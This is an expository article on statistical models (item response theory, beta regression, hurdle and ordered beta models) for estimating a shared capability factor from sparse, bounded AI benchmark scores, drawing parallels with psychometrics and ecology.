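# Beta and ordinal latent-variable models for AI benchmark scores: estimating a shared capability factor from bounded, saturating results

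## Benchmark scores and the idea of a shared factor

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers and outside testers run AI models. An AI model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly, from 0 to 1. With hundreds of AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, researchers have asked whether one or a few unobserved quantities could account for most of the scores. Statisticians call such a quantity a factor, or latent variable, and researchers mostly look for one called general capability. The statistical models they use come largely from psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, and from ecology. Both fields worked with similarly bounded data long before AI benchmarks existed.

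### The score table

The data form a table with AI models as rows and benchmarks as columns. Each cell holds a score or is empty. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Interpreting ECI* that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 0.78 on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.19 on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark.

A table of AI models against benchmarks is mostly empty. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) dropped every AI model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and the remaining 1,324 scores still filled only 19% of the cells for 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected scores from release posts, technical reports and public leaderboards for 188 AI models and 316 benchmarks, and found a score for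 only 7.6% of the pairs. After they merged near-duplicates and discarded rows and columns with few scores, 84 AI models and 133 benchmarks remained, with 23.3% of the cells filled.

The gaps are also not random. A disproportionate share of the scores come from popular AI models on popular benchmarks, and developers report newer AI models on different benchmarks from older ones. The table used in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) includes eight older question-answering benchmarks that have no results for AI models released after mid-2024, and no frontier AI model has a score on any of them.

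A plain average is therefore unreliable when AI models have taken different benchmarks. GPT-5 mini would average 0.78 if it had taken only the competition problems and 0.19 if it had taken only FrontierMath, a difference due entirely to the choice of test. Educational testing has long faced the same problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, note that total scores work well when everyone answers the same questions but become weak, or unusable, when people answer different ones. One could keep only the AI models that share a full set of benchmarks, but few would remain. The largest complete block that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report for 13 benchmarks contains six AI models.

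### Capability, difficulty and slope

The way out is to estimate how hard each benchmark is along with how capable each AI model is. Ho and colleagues write the expected score of an AI model on a benchmark as

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the AI model's capability, meaning its value on the factor. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which the expected score reaches its midpoint, here 0.5. The slope α sets how fast the expected score rises with capability. The logistic link function σ maps any real number to a number between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve.

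A small invented example shows how this corrects a ranking based on average scores. AI model P took only an easy benchmark and scored 0.73. AI model Q took only a hard one and scored 0.50, so P has the higher average. A third AI model, R, took both and scored 0.73 on the easy benchmark and 0.27 on the hard one. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Since σ(1) = 0.73, P and R both have a capability of 1. Since σ(−1) = 0.27, the difficulty of the hard benchmark is one unit above R's capability, at 2. A score of 0.50 means that capability equals difficulty, so Q's capability is also 2, which is higher than P's. P and Q can be compared only because R took both benchmarks, which puts them on the same scale. With real data, the computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from scores that also contain noise.

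Setting the easy benchmark at 0 was arbitrary, but some zero point has to be chosen, because adding the same number to every C and every D doesn't change the expected scores. Multiplying every C and D by a positive constant and dividing the slopes by it doesn't change them either, so the unit also has to be chosen. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an old commonsense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A capability of 2.6 is therefore informative only in comparison with the values for other AI models or benchmarks.

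Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows the effect of slope by comparing two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability scale computed from many benchmarks. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. When an AI model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* likens a benchmark to an instrument whose difficulty is the point at which it is most sensitive and whose slope determines how wide a range it covers. A steep benchmark separates models of similar capability well but saturates quickly as models improve.

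The formula comes from education, where examiners wanted to compare students who had taken different exams. Item response theory, which grew out of this work, starts from individual questions, or items. Chen and colleagues trace its ancestry to Charles Spearman's 1904 factor model of intelligence. In 1960 Georg Rasch modelled the probability of a right answer as a logistic function of the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Frederic Lord and Allan Birnbaum developed the two-parameter logistic model, which gives each question its own slope, in the 1950s and 1960s. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to language models question by question. The model assumes local independence, which means that for a student of a given ability, answering one question correctly doesn't change the probability of answering another correctly.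 If that holds and the properties of the questions are known, any subset of them can be used to place a student on the common scale.

Ho and colleagues treat whole benchmarks as single questions, because results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. When an answer is simply right or wrong, the curve that gives the chance of a right answer fully specifies the statistical model. Benchmark scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the model must also describe how they scatter around the curve. Ho and colleagues fitted their model by least squares, which counts a miss of 0.03 the same wherever on the curve it occurs.

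The logistic curve is also more a convenient assumption than an empirical finding. Ho and colleagues reasoned that accuracy should rise roughly linearly with capability except where the benchmark is too easy or too hard, and they used the S-curve as a smooth approximation. Real benchmark scores often depart from the curve at its ends, because guessing earns an average of 0.25 on a four-option test and errors in the answer key can prevent a perfect score.

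### Why straight lines fit badly

Linear factor analysis was psychologists' standard tool for finding shared factors well before item response theory, and most analysts would still try it first. It models each score as a constant, plus a loading (the counterpart of the slope) times the factor, plus normally distributed noise of constant size. Principal component analysis, a close relative, finds the weighted sums of the columns that capture most of the variation in the table. Both methods rely on correlations or covariances, which measure linear relationships, so bounded scores cause several related problems for them.

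The most obvious problem with a linear model is that it can predict scores above the maximum of 1. On a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the logistic curve gives AI models with capabilities of 0 and 1 expected scores of 0.50 and 0.73. A straight line through those two points predicts a score of 1.19 at a capability of 3, where the logistic curve predicts 0.95.

Scores also scatter less near the ceiling. If a benchmark has 100 independent questions, chance alone gives the observed score a standard deviation of 0.05 when the expected score is 0.50, but only 0.014 when it is 0.98. Other sources add to this noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put the variation between repeated runs at 1 to 3 points out of 100, and report that changing the testing software can shift a score by more than 5. But there is little room for scatter above 0.98, whatever its cause. A method that assumes constant noise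 will therefore misjudge the difference in capability that a gap between two scores represents. With a slope of 1, the step from 0.50 to 0.53 corresponds to 0.12 units of capability, while the step from 0.95 to 0.98 corresponds to 0.95 units, about eight times as much.

The most damaging effect is on the correlations, since these are what linear factor analysis works from. It shows best on a saturated benchmark, one on which all the AI models compared score near the attainable maximum. (*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter, statistical version of the idea: the best AI models can no longer be told apart, and their scores have reached a ceiling.) Take five levels of capability and two benchmarks with a slope of 1, one hard and one saturated:

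| Capability | Expected score, hard benchmark (difficulty 2) | Expected score, saturated benchmark (difficulty −3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.999 |

A single factor completely determines both columns, but their correlation is only 0.88 because the second column levels off and the first does not. If each benchmark has 100 questions, so that chance affects the scores, and a large group of AI models is spread evenly over the five levels, the correlation drops to 0.71. Two hard benchmarks of this kind would correlate at 0.98. Among the AI models at the top three levels, the correlation drops to 0.37, compared with 0.93 for two hard benchmarks, because the expected scores on the saturated benchmark differ by less than one question in a hundred across the last three rows.

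An analyst with only these correlations would conclude that the saturated benchmark measures something else. The bend can mislead even without noise. Two saturated benchmarks like the one in the table would then correlate perfectly with each other, as would two hard ones, but a hard benchmark and a saturated one would correlate at only 0.88. A single linear factor cannot produce that pattern, so linear factor analysis would report two factors even though there is only one.

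The same thing happens at the floor. On hard tasks nearly every AI model fails, so success hardly varies with ability and the curve looks flat. *CurveShift* (2026) describes a simulation with tasks whose true slope was 1.0. Reducing each AI model's success rate on a task to a pass or fail, and then fitting the two-parameter logistic model, gave an estimated slope of 0.49. Fitting the original success rates with a suitable distribution raised the estimate to 0.83. The simulation concerns single tasks and the effect of discarding information rather than linear factor analysis itself, but the same mechanism affects the results in the table above.

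Accounting for the bounded scale of benchmark scores matters less than one might expect when the aim is to fill in missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran the same two-factor method on raw scores and on scores transformed with the logit, the inverse of the logistic link, which stretches the ends of the scale. The median error in their validation runs was 5.95 points out of 100 on raw scores and 5.20 on transformed scores. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) gives stronger support for the simple approach. It predicts scores with a linear method that assumes they are normally distributed, even though statistical tests reject normality for most of the benchmarks, and it found that logits brought no gain for one family of its criteria for choosing benchmarks.

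These results are useful evidence, but they concern errors measured in score points. Near the ceiling, large differences in capability produce tiny differences in score. With a slope of 1, a rise from 0.990 to 0.995 corresponds to 0.7 units of capability, but it is only half a percentage point, too small to matter when methods are compared on prediction error. A method can therefore predict scores well and still be poor at estimating where the strongest AI models lie on the factor, or how uncertain those positions are.

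### The parallel with ecology

Vegetation surveys also produce tables of bounded numbers. Each row is a site, each column is a species, and each cell records the share of the site that the species covers. The documentation for the R package gllvm uses a survey of seaweed along the coast of southern California as an example. The 2016 data cover 44 transects, which are fixed lines along which divers record what grows, and the 42 species found on at least two of them. Three quarters of the 1,848 cells are zero.

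The 42 species respond to shared conditions, such as depth and exposure to waves, that vary from place to place and favour some species while discouraging others. When ecologists have not measured these gradients, they can treat them as factors and infer them from which species occur together. The seaweed example has two such factors, alongside two conditions that the surveyors recorded, the rockiness of the seabed and the density of giant kelp. The statistical problem is nearly the same for AI benchmark scores, with AI models in place of transects, benchmarks in place of species, and capability in place of an unmeasured gradient.

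Unlike a gradient, which can help one seaweed and harm another, more capability ought to raise the score on every benchmark. More important, an empty cell in the score table usually means that nobody tested the model on that benchmark, whereas a zero in the seaweed table means that divers looked for the species and didn't find it.

Ecologists analyze such tables with generalized linear latent variable models (GLLVMs), which explain many non-normal responses jointly by a few factors. Chen and colleagues show that linear factor analysis and item response theory are both special cases of this framework. The two methods differ mainly in the distribution they give each response, which is normal in factor analysis and binary (right or wrong) in item response theory. The usual candidate for a share between 0 and 1 is the beta distribution, which is defined on that interval. Psychometricians have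 used it too. *β³-IRT* (2019) describes a model that Yvonnick Noel and Bruno Dauvier published in 2007, with beta-distributed responses around a logistic curve but no separate slope for each item. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) comes even closer to the benchmark problem by applying a beta item response model to people's scores on whole tests and handling scores at the very bottom and top of the scale with a separate set of equations.

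The tools exist, but it is still unclear whether they can recover a shared capability factor from a table that is mostly empty and has many scores near the minimum or maximum, and whether their uncertainty estimates are wide where there is little evidence. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives reason to ask. It fitted a statistical model with four factors to a table with 6% of its cells filled and about six scores per test-taker. Several incompatible solutions fitted the scores equally well, and repeated runs gave different answers until the model's builders added assumptions from outside the data.

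## The beta distribution as a description of an accuracy score

The logistic curve gives only the expected score, so a statistical model must also describe how actual scores vary around it. The beta distribution is a natural choice because it stays between 0 and 1 and its spread shrinks as the expected score approaches either end.

### Mean and precision

Textbooks usually write the beta distribution with two shape parameters, p and q, neither of which means much for a benchmark. Ferrari and Cribari-Neto (2004), in *Beta Regression for Modelling Rates and Proportions*, rewrote it in terms of its mean and dispersion, so that an equation could predict the mean directly. Cribari-Neto and Zeileis (2010), in *Beta Regression in R*, set out this version with a mean μ = p/(p + q) and a precision φ = p + q. The density of a score y between 0 and 1 is then

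f(y) = Γ(φ) / [Γ(μφ) Γ((1−μ)φ)] × y^(μφ−1) × (1−y)^((1−μ)φ−1),

and the variance is

Var(y) = μ(1−μ) / (1+φ).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The fraction containing it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a benchmark, μ is the expected score from the logistic curve, and φ is another parameter to estimate. The larger φ is, the closer scores stay to the curve.

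The two exponents determine the shape:

| Expected score μ | Precision φ | Standard deviation | Shape of the density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.35 | U-shaped, rising without limit at both ends |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.29 | flat |
| 0.50 | 24 | 0.10 | symmetric hump |
| 0.95 | 24 | 0.044 | peak at 0.99, with a long tail to the left |
| 0.98 | 24 | 0.028 | rising without limit towards 1 |

The density in the last row has a different shape from the one above it because φ(1−μ) is below 1. This makes the exponent on (1−y) negative, so the density grows without limit as y approaches 1, although the area under it stays finite. With φ = 24, this happens when the expected score is above 0.958. The same happens at 0 when φμ is below 1.

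A density concentrated near 1 reasonably describes strong AI models on an easy benchmark, but it makes the fit sensitive to small differences between top scores. In the last row, the density at 0.999 is four times the density at 0.99, and it is infinite at exactly 1, so scores of 1 need separate treatment. Guessing and faulty answer keys keep real scores away from 0 and 1, and accounting for them requires changing the curve for μ rather than the distribution around it.

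### How many questions a precision is worth

Suppose an AI model answers n independent, randomly drawn questions and has a chance μ of getting each one right. Its score then has variance μ(1−μ)/n. A beta distribution with mean μ and precision φ has variance μ(1−μ)/(1+φ), so the two variances are equal at every μ when φ = n − 1. An analyst can therefore interpret a precision of φ as a test of φ + 1 questions. The two distributions still differ. A 25-question test has 26 possible scores, and an AI model with an expected score of 0.95 gets a perfect one 28% of the time. The beta distribution is continuous, so it gives a perfect score zero probability.

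If a group of AI models has an expected score of 0.5 and actual scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance is 0.01, so 1 + φ = 0.25/0.01 = 25 and φ = 24. On a 25-question benchmark, sampling error from the limited number of questions would explain all of this variance. On a 500-question benchmark, it would produce a variance of only 0.0005, or 5% of the total, so the other 95% must have another source.

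Even 5% is too high, because the AI models all answer the same 500 questions. An AI model that always got the same half right would score 0.5 every time, with no scatter.

Randomness in the AI model's own answers doesn't explain the excess variance either. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance on a question into a part from which question is drawn and a part from sampling the answer. With right-or-wrong marking and one attempt per question, the two parts add up to μ(1−μ), so the formula for question sampling already includes both. The excess must come from something that affects many answers together.

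The test setup can do this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats questions, prompt wordings and repeated runs as random sources of error, whose effects shrink as testers average over more of them. The effects of the scoring method and of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly an AI model picks its words, shrink only if testers average over different setups. In a table that combines scores from many developers, differences between setups look like scatter around the curve. A standard setup would reduce these differences, but it wouldn't make scores exactly repeatable. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that scores still varied from run to run at temperature 0.

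The other likely source of low precision is a factor that the equations omit. An AI model trained unusually heavily on mathematics will beat its expected score on many mathematics questions at once, and in a statistical model with a single capability factor, this can only appear as low precision. A small φ may therefore reflect noisy testing or a missing factor, and an analyst can't tell which from φ alone.

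A fitted precision can be far below the value expected from the number of questions. Li and Shin, in *An Extended Two-parameter Logistic Item Response Model to Handle Continuous Responses*, analysed a programming test that 1,732 people took at a South Korean company. Its 12 items had estimated precisions between 0.76 and 9.53. The item with the lowest precision had 110 subtasks, and its precision would have been about 108 if successes and failures on them had been independent. People evidently tended to complete most of the subtasks or very few of them. Cribari-Neto and Zeileis recommend beta regression for data like these, where each score is a proportion of many trials that are not independent.

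An item can have high precision and still be a poor measure of the factor. Two of Li and Shin's items had similar precision, 8.87 and 9.53, but their slopes were 0.48 and 1.46. Scores on the first item stayed close to a curve that hardly rose as ability increased. By Li and Shin's measure, ability accounted for 19% of the dispersion in the first item and 81% in the second.

### Beta response models in psychometrics

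Fumiko Samejima derived the first model of this kind for continuous scores in 1973 by taking a model for ordered grades and letting the number of grades go to infinity. As Li and Shin explain, her continuous response model assumes that the logit of a score is normally distributed. It does not use the beta distribution. *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory* (2023) applies the model to algorithms instead of people. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Ensembles using Item Response Theory* (2021) uses a later form, in which the estimate of ability is a weighted average of the transformed scores, after an adjustment for each item's difficulty and scale.

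Samejima's model is easy to compute, but it gives a lot of weight to small differences near the ceiling. On a 500-question benchmark, four more right answers raise a score from 0.990 to 0.998. On the logit scale, that step is as large as the one from 0.50 to 0.83, and the model treats the two as equally informative. The beta distribution gives less weight to the step near the ceiling. By Li and Shin's formula, with φ = 24 and a slope of 1, a score carries about five times as much information about capability when the expected score is 0.5 as when it is 0.98.

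Noel and Dauvier's 2007 beta model assumes that when people respond, one force pulls the answer towards 0, another pulls it towards 1, and the response falls in between. Li and Shin doubt that this describes a percentage of correct answers. The model also makes the precision, φ, lowest where ability equals difficulty and higher in both directions, so the scatter changes with ability. If φ is 24 at its lowest point, it reaches 55 where the expected score is 0.95, as if the benchmark grew from 25 questions to 56 as AI models improved. The beta model in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* has the same property. Li and Shin instead give each item a constant precision, which matches question sampling.

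*β³-IRT* puts ability θ and difficulty δ on a scale from 0 to 1 and sets the two shape parameters to (θ/δ)^a and ((1−θ)/(1−δ))^a, where a controls the slope. When a is above 1, the expected score follows the usual S-curve. When a is between 0 and 1, the curve is steepest at the two ends and flattest in the middle. When a is negative, the curve falls, so more able test takers do worse. In data from 33 online courses, about 46% of the questions had values of a between −1 and 1, which give curves that are not S-shaped, and about 10% had negative values. In a separate experiment with machine-learning classifiers, the examples with negative values were mostly ones with wrong labels, which suggests that negative values could help find faulty answer keys.

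The formula for the expected score in *β³-IRT* rearranges to σ(a(logit θ − logit δ)), which is the ordinary logistic curve with ability and difficulty measured on a logit scale. The curves have new shapes only because ability is plotted on a scale from 0 to 1.

The paper's main result is that *β³-IRT* predicted better on all 33 courses than a version of Noel and Dauvier's model with slopes. The paper attributes this to *β³-IRT*'s more flexible curves. But both models were trained only on their expected scores, and they can produce the same sets of expected scores, so the advantage must come from the fitting. One likely reason is that the *β³-IRT* runs started from each student's counts of right and wrong answers, while the other model's runs started from random values.

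### Two approaches to AI models in 2026

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies the beta distribution to language models in a method called Beta-IRT. Its items are single questions rather than whole benchmarks. The response is either the probability that an AI model gives to the correct option or the share of its repeated attempts that succeed. The mean response follows the logistic curve, and a precision parameter φ sets the scatter around it.

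Truong and colleagues wanted to calibrate questions, meaning to estimate their difficulties and slopes, with fewer test takers. They first simulated 100 questions with equal slopes. Beta-IRT recovered the difficulties almost perfectly from two test takers, with a typical error below 0.05 when the difficulties had a standard deviation of 1. The usual method, which uses only right and wrong answers, needed at least 64 test takers. When slopes also varied, Beta-IRT's error stayed below 0.7 at every sample size, and the usual method came close to that only with 128 test takers.

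Continuous responses do reduce the number of test takers needed, but the reduction depends on how much information each response contains. The simulated probabilities had noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. At an expected value of 0.5, this is equivalent to the noise from 2,500 independent attempts, or a precision of 2,499, while the binary method got a single attempt per question. With probabilities that exact, one test taker would almost be enough to rank the questions by difficulty. A developer who can read the probabilities directly gets this detail with little extra work, though *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which also uses continuous responses, warns that they carry over any miscalibration in the AI model's confidence. A developer who has to estimate success rates by repeated sampling needs fewer test takers but more attempts from each. The result also does not carry over to a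 table of benchmark scores, where precisions may be closer to 24 than to 2,499.

Truong and colleagues also tested the method on 6,612 checkpoints of small language models trained on 25 data mixtures, using 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They calibrated the questions on five of the mixtures. For the other 20, they used only 50 questions per benchmark and tried to predict from smaller models which mixtures would give the best accuracy at one billion parameters. Beta-IRT matched the best conventional method on three benchmarks, beat the alternatives on four and found no useful trend on the other three. They attribute the failures to questions that were too similar. On BoolQ, where the method failed, question difficulties had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge, where it worked.

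In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) rank AI models on tasks such as translation and summarisation, where each answer gets a score between 0 and 1. They rejected the beta distribution, partly because it can't accommodate exact 0s and 1s and partly because it makes it harder to calculate which item to give next. Instead, they used a normal distribution with a logistic mean μ and a variance of kμ(1−μ). This is the beta variance with k = 1/(1+φ), and their estimates of k correspond to precisions φ between about 1 and 21.

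A normal distribution can assign probability to scores below 0 or above 1. Balkır and colleagues argue that the variance shrinks near the ends of the scale, which limits the problem there, but the distance to the ceiling shrinks faster than the standard deviation. With a precision of 24, the normal distribution puts 0.6% of its probability above 1 when the expected score is 0.80, 13% when it is 0.95 and 24% when it is 0.98. This is a strong reason to prefer the beta distribution for saturated benchmarks.

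The simpler method ranked models well. Balkır and colleagues tested 21 AI models on five datasets, with nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. Using 2% of the items, their procedure reached an average rank correlation of 0.75 with the full results, where 1 is perfect agreement. Random selection of the same share of items reached 0.62. But calibration took as much work as 68 full evaluations, so the method saves work overall only after about 70 further evaluations.

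They also checked the variance formula. In six of the nine combinations, it predicted the observed variances worse than a single constant would have. One of those six had the most accurate ranking, so a ranking can be accurate even when the variance is wrong, but the width of a credible interval depends directly on the variance. A beta distribution with constant precision has the same variance formula, so it would have failed the same check. However, these scores were for single answers, and some had been stretched to fill the range from 0 to 1, so the formula may do better on accuracy over hundreds of questions.

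## Scores of exactly 0 or 1

An analyst can't fit a beta distribution in the usual way to scores that include an exact 0 or 1, because the beta density is zero or infinite at those values. Fitting means comparing parameter values by their likelihood, which is the product of the densities at all the observed scores, so a single 0 or 1 makes the whole product zero or infinite. *Extended-support beta regression for [0,1] responses* (Kosmidis and Zeileis, 2025) points out that a larger sample doesn't help. Until version 3.2-0, the R package betareg returned an error when the data contained a 0 or a 1. Statisticians have proposed several repairs, and the right one depends partly on what the 0 or 1 means.

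### Two kinds of zero

Tang, Frye and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-inflated Beta distribution regression modeling*, studied how much ground two plant families covered in 180 plots in South Africa. One family was absent from 49% of the plots and the other from 31%. A plant may be absent because the plot is unsuitable or because it has not yet spread to a suitable plot. Surveyors can also overlook a plant, but Tang and colleagues did not address this error because detecting it generally takes more than one visit. Korhonen, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Joint Species Distribution Models for Percent Cover Data*, distinguish structural zeros, which come from the underlying ecological process, from sampling zeros, which come from inadequate sampling.

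A benchmark score of zero can be a structural zero, a sampling zero or the result of a marking error. An AI model that cannot accept images will get a structural zero on a test about photographs, however capable it is otherwise. A model with a 2% chance of answering each question correctly will get a sampling zero on 55% of 30-question tests, if its answers are independent. Marking software that cannot read a model's answers also produces a zero, but a second run with different software would expose the fault. The test's format helps distinguish these cases. On 100 four-option questions, random guessing gives a zero less than once in a trillion attempts, so a zero there almost certainly means something went wrong.

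Zero-inflated and hurdle models differ in how they produce zeros. A zero-inflated model has two sources of zeros. In the standard version for counts, a case is a structural zero with probability π and otherwise follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, which can also produce a zero, so P(0) = π + (1−π)e^(−λ). In a hurdle model, all zeros come from one source. One equation gives the probability of a zero, and another describes the nonzero values.

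Since the beta distribution never produces a zero, adding a separate probability of zero to it gives a hurdle model. Ospina and Ferrari (2007), in *Inflated Beta Distributions*, nevertheless called the result a zero-inflated beta distribution, and the name is still common. Tang and colleagues built a beta model with two real sources of zeros. They stretched the beta distribution to run from −a to 1 and recorded every negative value as 0. If V is the beta variable before stretching and c = a/(a+1), then

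P(0) = π + (1−π) P(V ≤ c).

The first term covers unsuitable plots and the second covers absence by chance. The data provide little basis for dividing the zeros between the two, so Tang and colleagues fixed *a* in advance and recommend a strong prior assumption about how often plots are unsuitable.

The number of questions helps analysts judge whether a zero is structural, meaning that the AI model cannot attempt the benchmark, or due to chance. Suppose that 10% of models cannot attempt a benchmark, and that a particular model's results elsewhere suggest it would answer 2% of the questions correctly if it can. If it scores 0 on 30 questions, the probability that the zero is structural is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.55), or 17%. If it scores 0 on 500 questions, the probability is above 99.9%. This calculation assumes independent answers, and the result changes a great deal when that assumption fails.

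### Clipping

The simplest fix is clipping, which replaces 0 with ε and 1 with 1−ε for some small ε. The beta model then needs no other changes or extra parameters. But the choice of ε can affect the estimates more than the score itself does.

Suppose the precision φ is 24 and an AI model gets a perfect score. Compare an expected score μ of 0.99 with one of 0.9. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, these correspond to capabilities 2.4 units apart. A perfect score stored as 1−ε adds

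(φ(1−μ) − 1) · log ε

to the log-likelihood, along with terms that hardly depend on ε. The multiplier of log ε is −0.76 for μ = 0.99 and 1.4 for μ = 0.9. Moving ε from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers log ε by 2.3, which adds 1.75 to the log-likelihood of 0.99 and takes 3.2 from that of 0.9. Support shifts towards 0.99 by about 5 log units, a factor of roughly 145, although the AI model has given exactly the same answers. Including the other terms, the perfect score favours 0.99 over 0.9 by a factor of about 1,200 when ε is 0.001 and about 177,000 when ε is 0.0001.

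Smithson and Verkuilen, in *A better lemon squeezer*, offered a rule that spares the analyst from choosing ε. It replaces every score y with

y* = (y(N − 1) + 0.5) / N,

where N is the number of observations. A score of 1 becomes 1 − 0.5/N, and the other scores move slightly towards the middle. The trouble is that N counts observations, whereas the information in a perfect score depends on the number of questions. It isn't even obvious which observations to count. The table that Ho and colleagues used has 1,324 scores, or about 35 per benchmark. Applying the rule to the whole table would turn a 1 into 0.9996, and applying it to a benchmark with 35 scores would turn it into 0.986. With φ = 24, the first version favours 0.99 over 0.9 by a factor of about 10,000 and the second by a factor of about 4.

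Kosmidis and Zeileis show the same sensitivity in real data. They reanalyzed one of Smithson and Verkuilen's examples, the reading scores of 44 children, 13 of whom had perfect scores, to test whether the relation between IQ and reading differed between dyslexic and other children. The evidence for a difference ranged from weak to strong depending on the size of the shift, and it was weaker when the shifted scores were closer to the real ones. They could reproduce the published figures only by shifting just the perfect scores, which is not quite what the formula prescribes.

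Korhonen and colleagues consider the shift credible when there are few zeros and ones, though that may mean very few. Molenaar, Cúri and Bazán (2022), in *Zero and One Inflated Item Response Theory Models for Bounded Continuous Data*, found that such adjustments could greatly change the parameter estimates even when only 5% of responses were at one of the bounds.

### Separate equations for the ends

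A hurdle beta model leaves the scores as they are and gives the zeros and ones their own probabilities. In the version that Korhonen and colleagues use,

P(y = 0) = ρ₀,
P(y = 1) = (1 − ρ₀)ρ₁,
density for 0 < y < 1: (1 − ρ₀)(1 − ρ₁) f(y; μ, φ),

where f is the beta density. For a benchmark with a single capability factor C, each probability would have its own logistic equation, such as logit ρ₀ = a₀ + b₀C and logit ρ₁ = a₁ + b₁C, alongside the usual logit μ = α(C − D).

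This flexibility is useful when zeros have a different cause from other scores. For example, an analyst could include an indicator for whether an AI model accepts images in the equation for ρ₀ but not in the other two. Ospina and Ferrari (2011), in *A general class of zero-or-one inflated beta regression models*, give the example of the share of spending that goes on mobile phones, which is zero for some people. The factors that affect whether someone spends anything on mobile phones may differ from those that affect how much phone users spend.

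Modeling exact 0s and 1s separately takes seven parameters per benchmark, compared with three for the plain beta model. A typical benchmark has about 35 scores, of which perhaps two are perfect, so the data provide little information about a₁ and b₁. In addition, μ is now the expected score only among results strictly between 0 and 1. If μ is 0.9 and an AI model has a 30% chance of a perfect score and no chance of a zero, its overall expected score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93.

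Fitting also becomes harder, because an analyst of benchmark scores has to fit all three equations together. Capability is unobserved and appears in each of them. When the predictors are observed and the parts share no parameters, the likelihood splits into separate factors, so an analyst can fit the zeros, the ones and the values between independently. Ospina and Ferrari show this for their model, and Queiroz, Brachem and colleagues (2026) rely on it in *Bayesian structured additive quantile regression for inflated bounded data*.

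Kubinec criticises hurdle models in *Ordered Beta Regression* because they allow one cause to raise the chances of both a 0 and a 1. He reanalysed a study of the spread of voting rights in Europe, which measured suffrage on a scale from 0 to 100. According to the hurdle model, rising GDP made both zero suffrage and full suffrage more likely and anything in between less likely. The model's estimate of GDP's overall effect was zero. With his own method, Kubinec estimated a strongly positive effect, which he considers more natural for a single scale of democratic inclusion. The equivalent for benchmarks would be a capability factor that made AI models more likely both to fail every question and to answer every question correctly.

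Kubinec accepts that separate processes sometimes exist. For example, zero suffrage could mark a dictatorship, a different type of regime, rather than the lowest point on a scale of inclusion. He considers separate processes at both ends rarer. For benchmarks, a partial remedy within the hurdle model is to require b₀ to be negative and b₁ to be positive. More capability then always makes a zero less likely and, among AI models that score above zero, a perfect score more likely, but the model still has the extra parameters.

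### One equation and two cutpoints

Kubinec's alternative, the ordered beta model, uses one equation for the whole range. Writing η for α(C − D), it sets

P(y = 0) = 1 − σ(η − k₁),
P(y = 1) = σ(η − k₂),
density for 0 < y < 1: [σ(η − k₁) − σ(η − k₂)] f(y; σ(η), φ),

with cutpoints k₁ < k₂. As capability rises, the chance of a 0 can only fall and the chance of a 1 can only rise. If the cutpoints move far apart in opposite directions, both chances vanish and the plain beta model returns. Each benchmark needs five parameters.

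A perfect score now contributes an ordinary probability to the likelihood, with no ε to choose. This also limits the score's influence. Whatever the value of k₂, a perfect score is at most 11 times as probable at μ = 0.99 as at μ = 0.9, the ratio of the two odds (99 to 1 against 9 to 1).

Kubinec compared the methods on 10,000 datasets simulated from the ordered beta model, which gave that model an advantage. Beta regression on shifted scores underestimated effects by about a third, and its 90% intervals contained the true effect only 12% of the time. The hurdle model was nearly unbiased, but the variance of its estimated effects was about ten times that of the ordered beta model. Even the ordered beta model's intervals contained the true effect only 76% of the time. In the suffrage data, where the true process is unknown, ordinary linear regression predicted best.

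Molenaar, Cúri and Bazán reached almost the same structure from psychometrics. Despite the words "zero and one inflated" in the title of their paper, their models have neither two sources of zeros nor separate causes for the two ends. The manual for Molenaar's software, Molenaar (2026), in *Fit Bounded Continuous Item Response Theory Models to Data*, gives the equations for a person with ability θ on an item with slope α:

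P(0) = σ(γ₀ − αθ) and P(1) = σ(αθ − γ₁).

The same α and θ also determine where scores between 0 and 1 fall, so Kubinec's objection to hurdle models doesn't apply. The beta version differs from his model mainly in the scatter, because it uses Noel and Dauvier's distribution, in which precision changes with ability.

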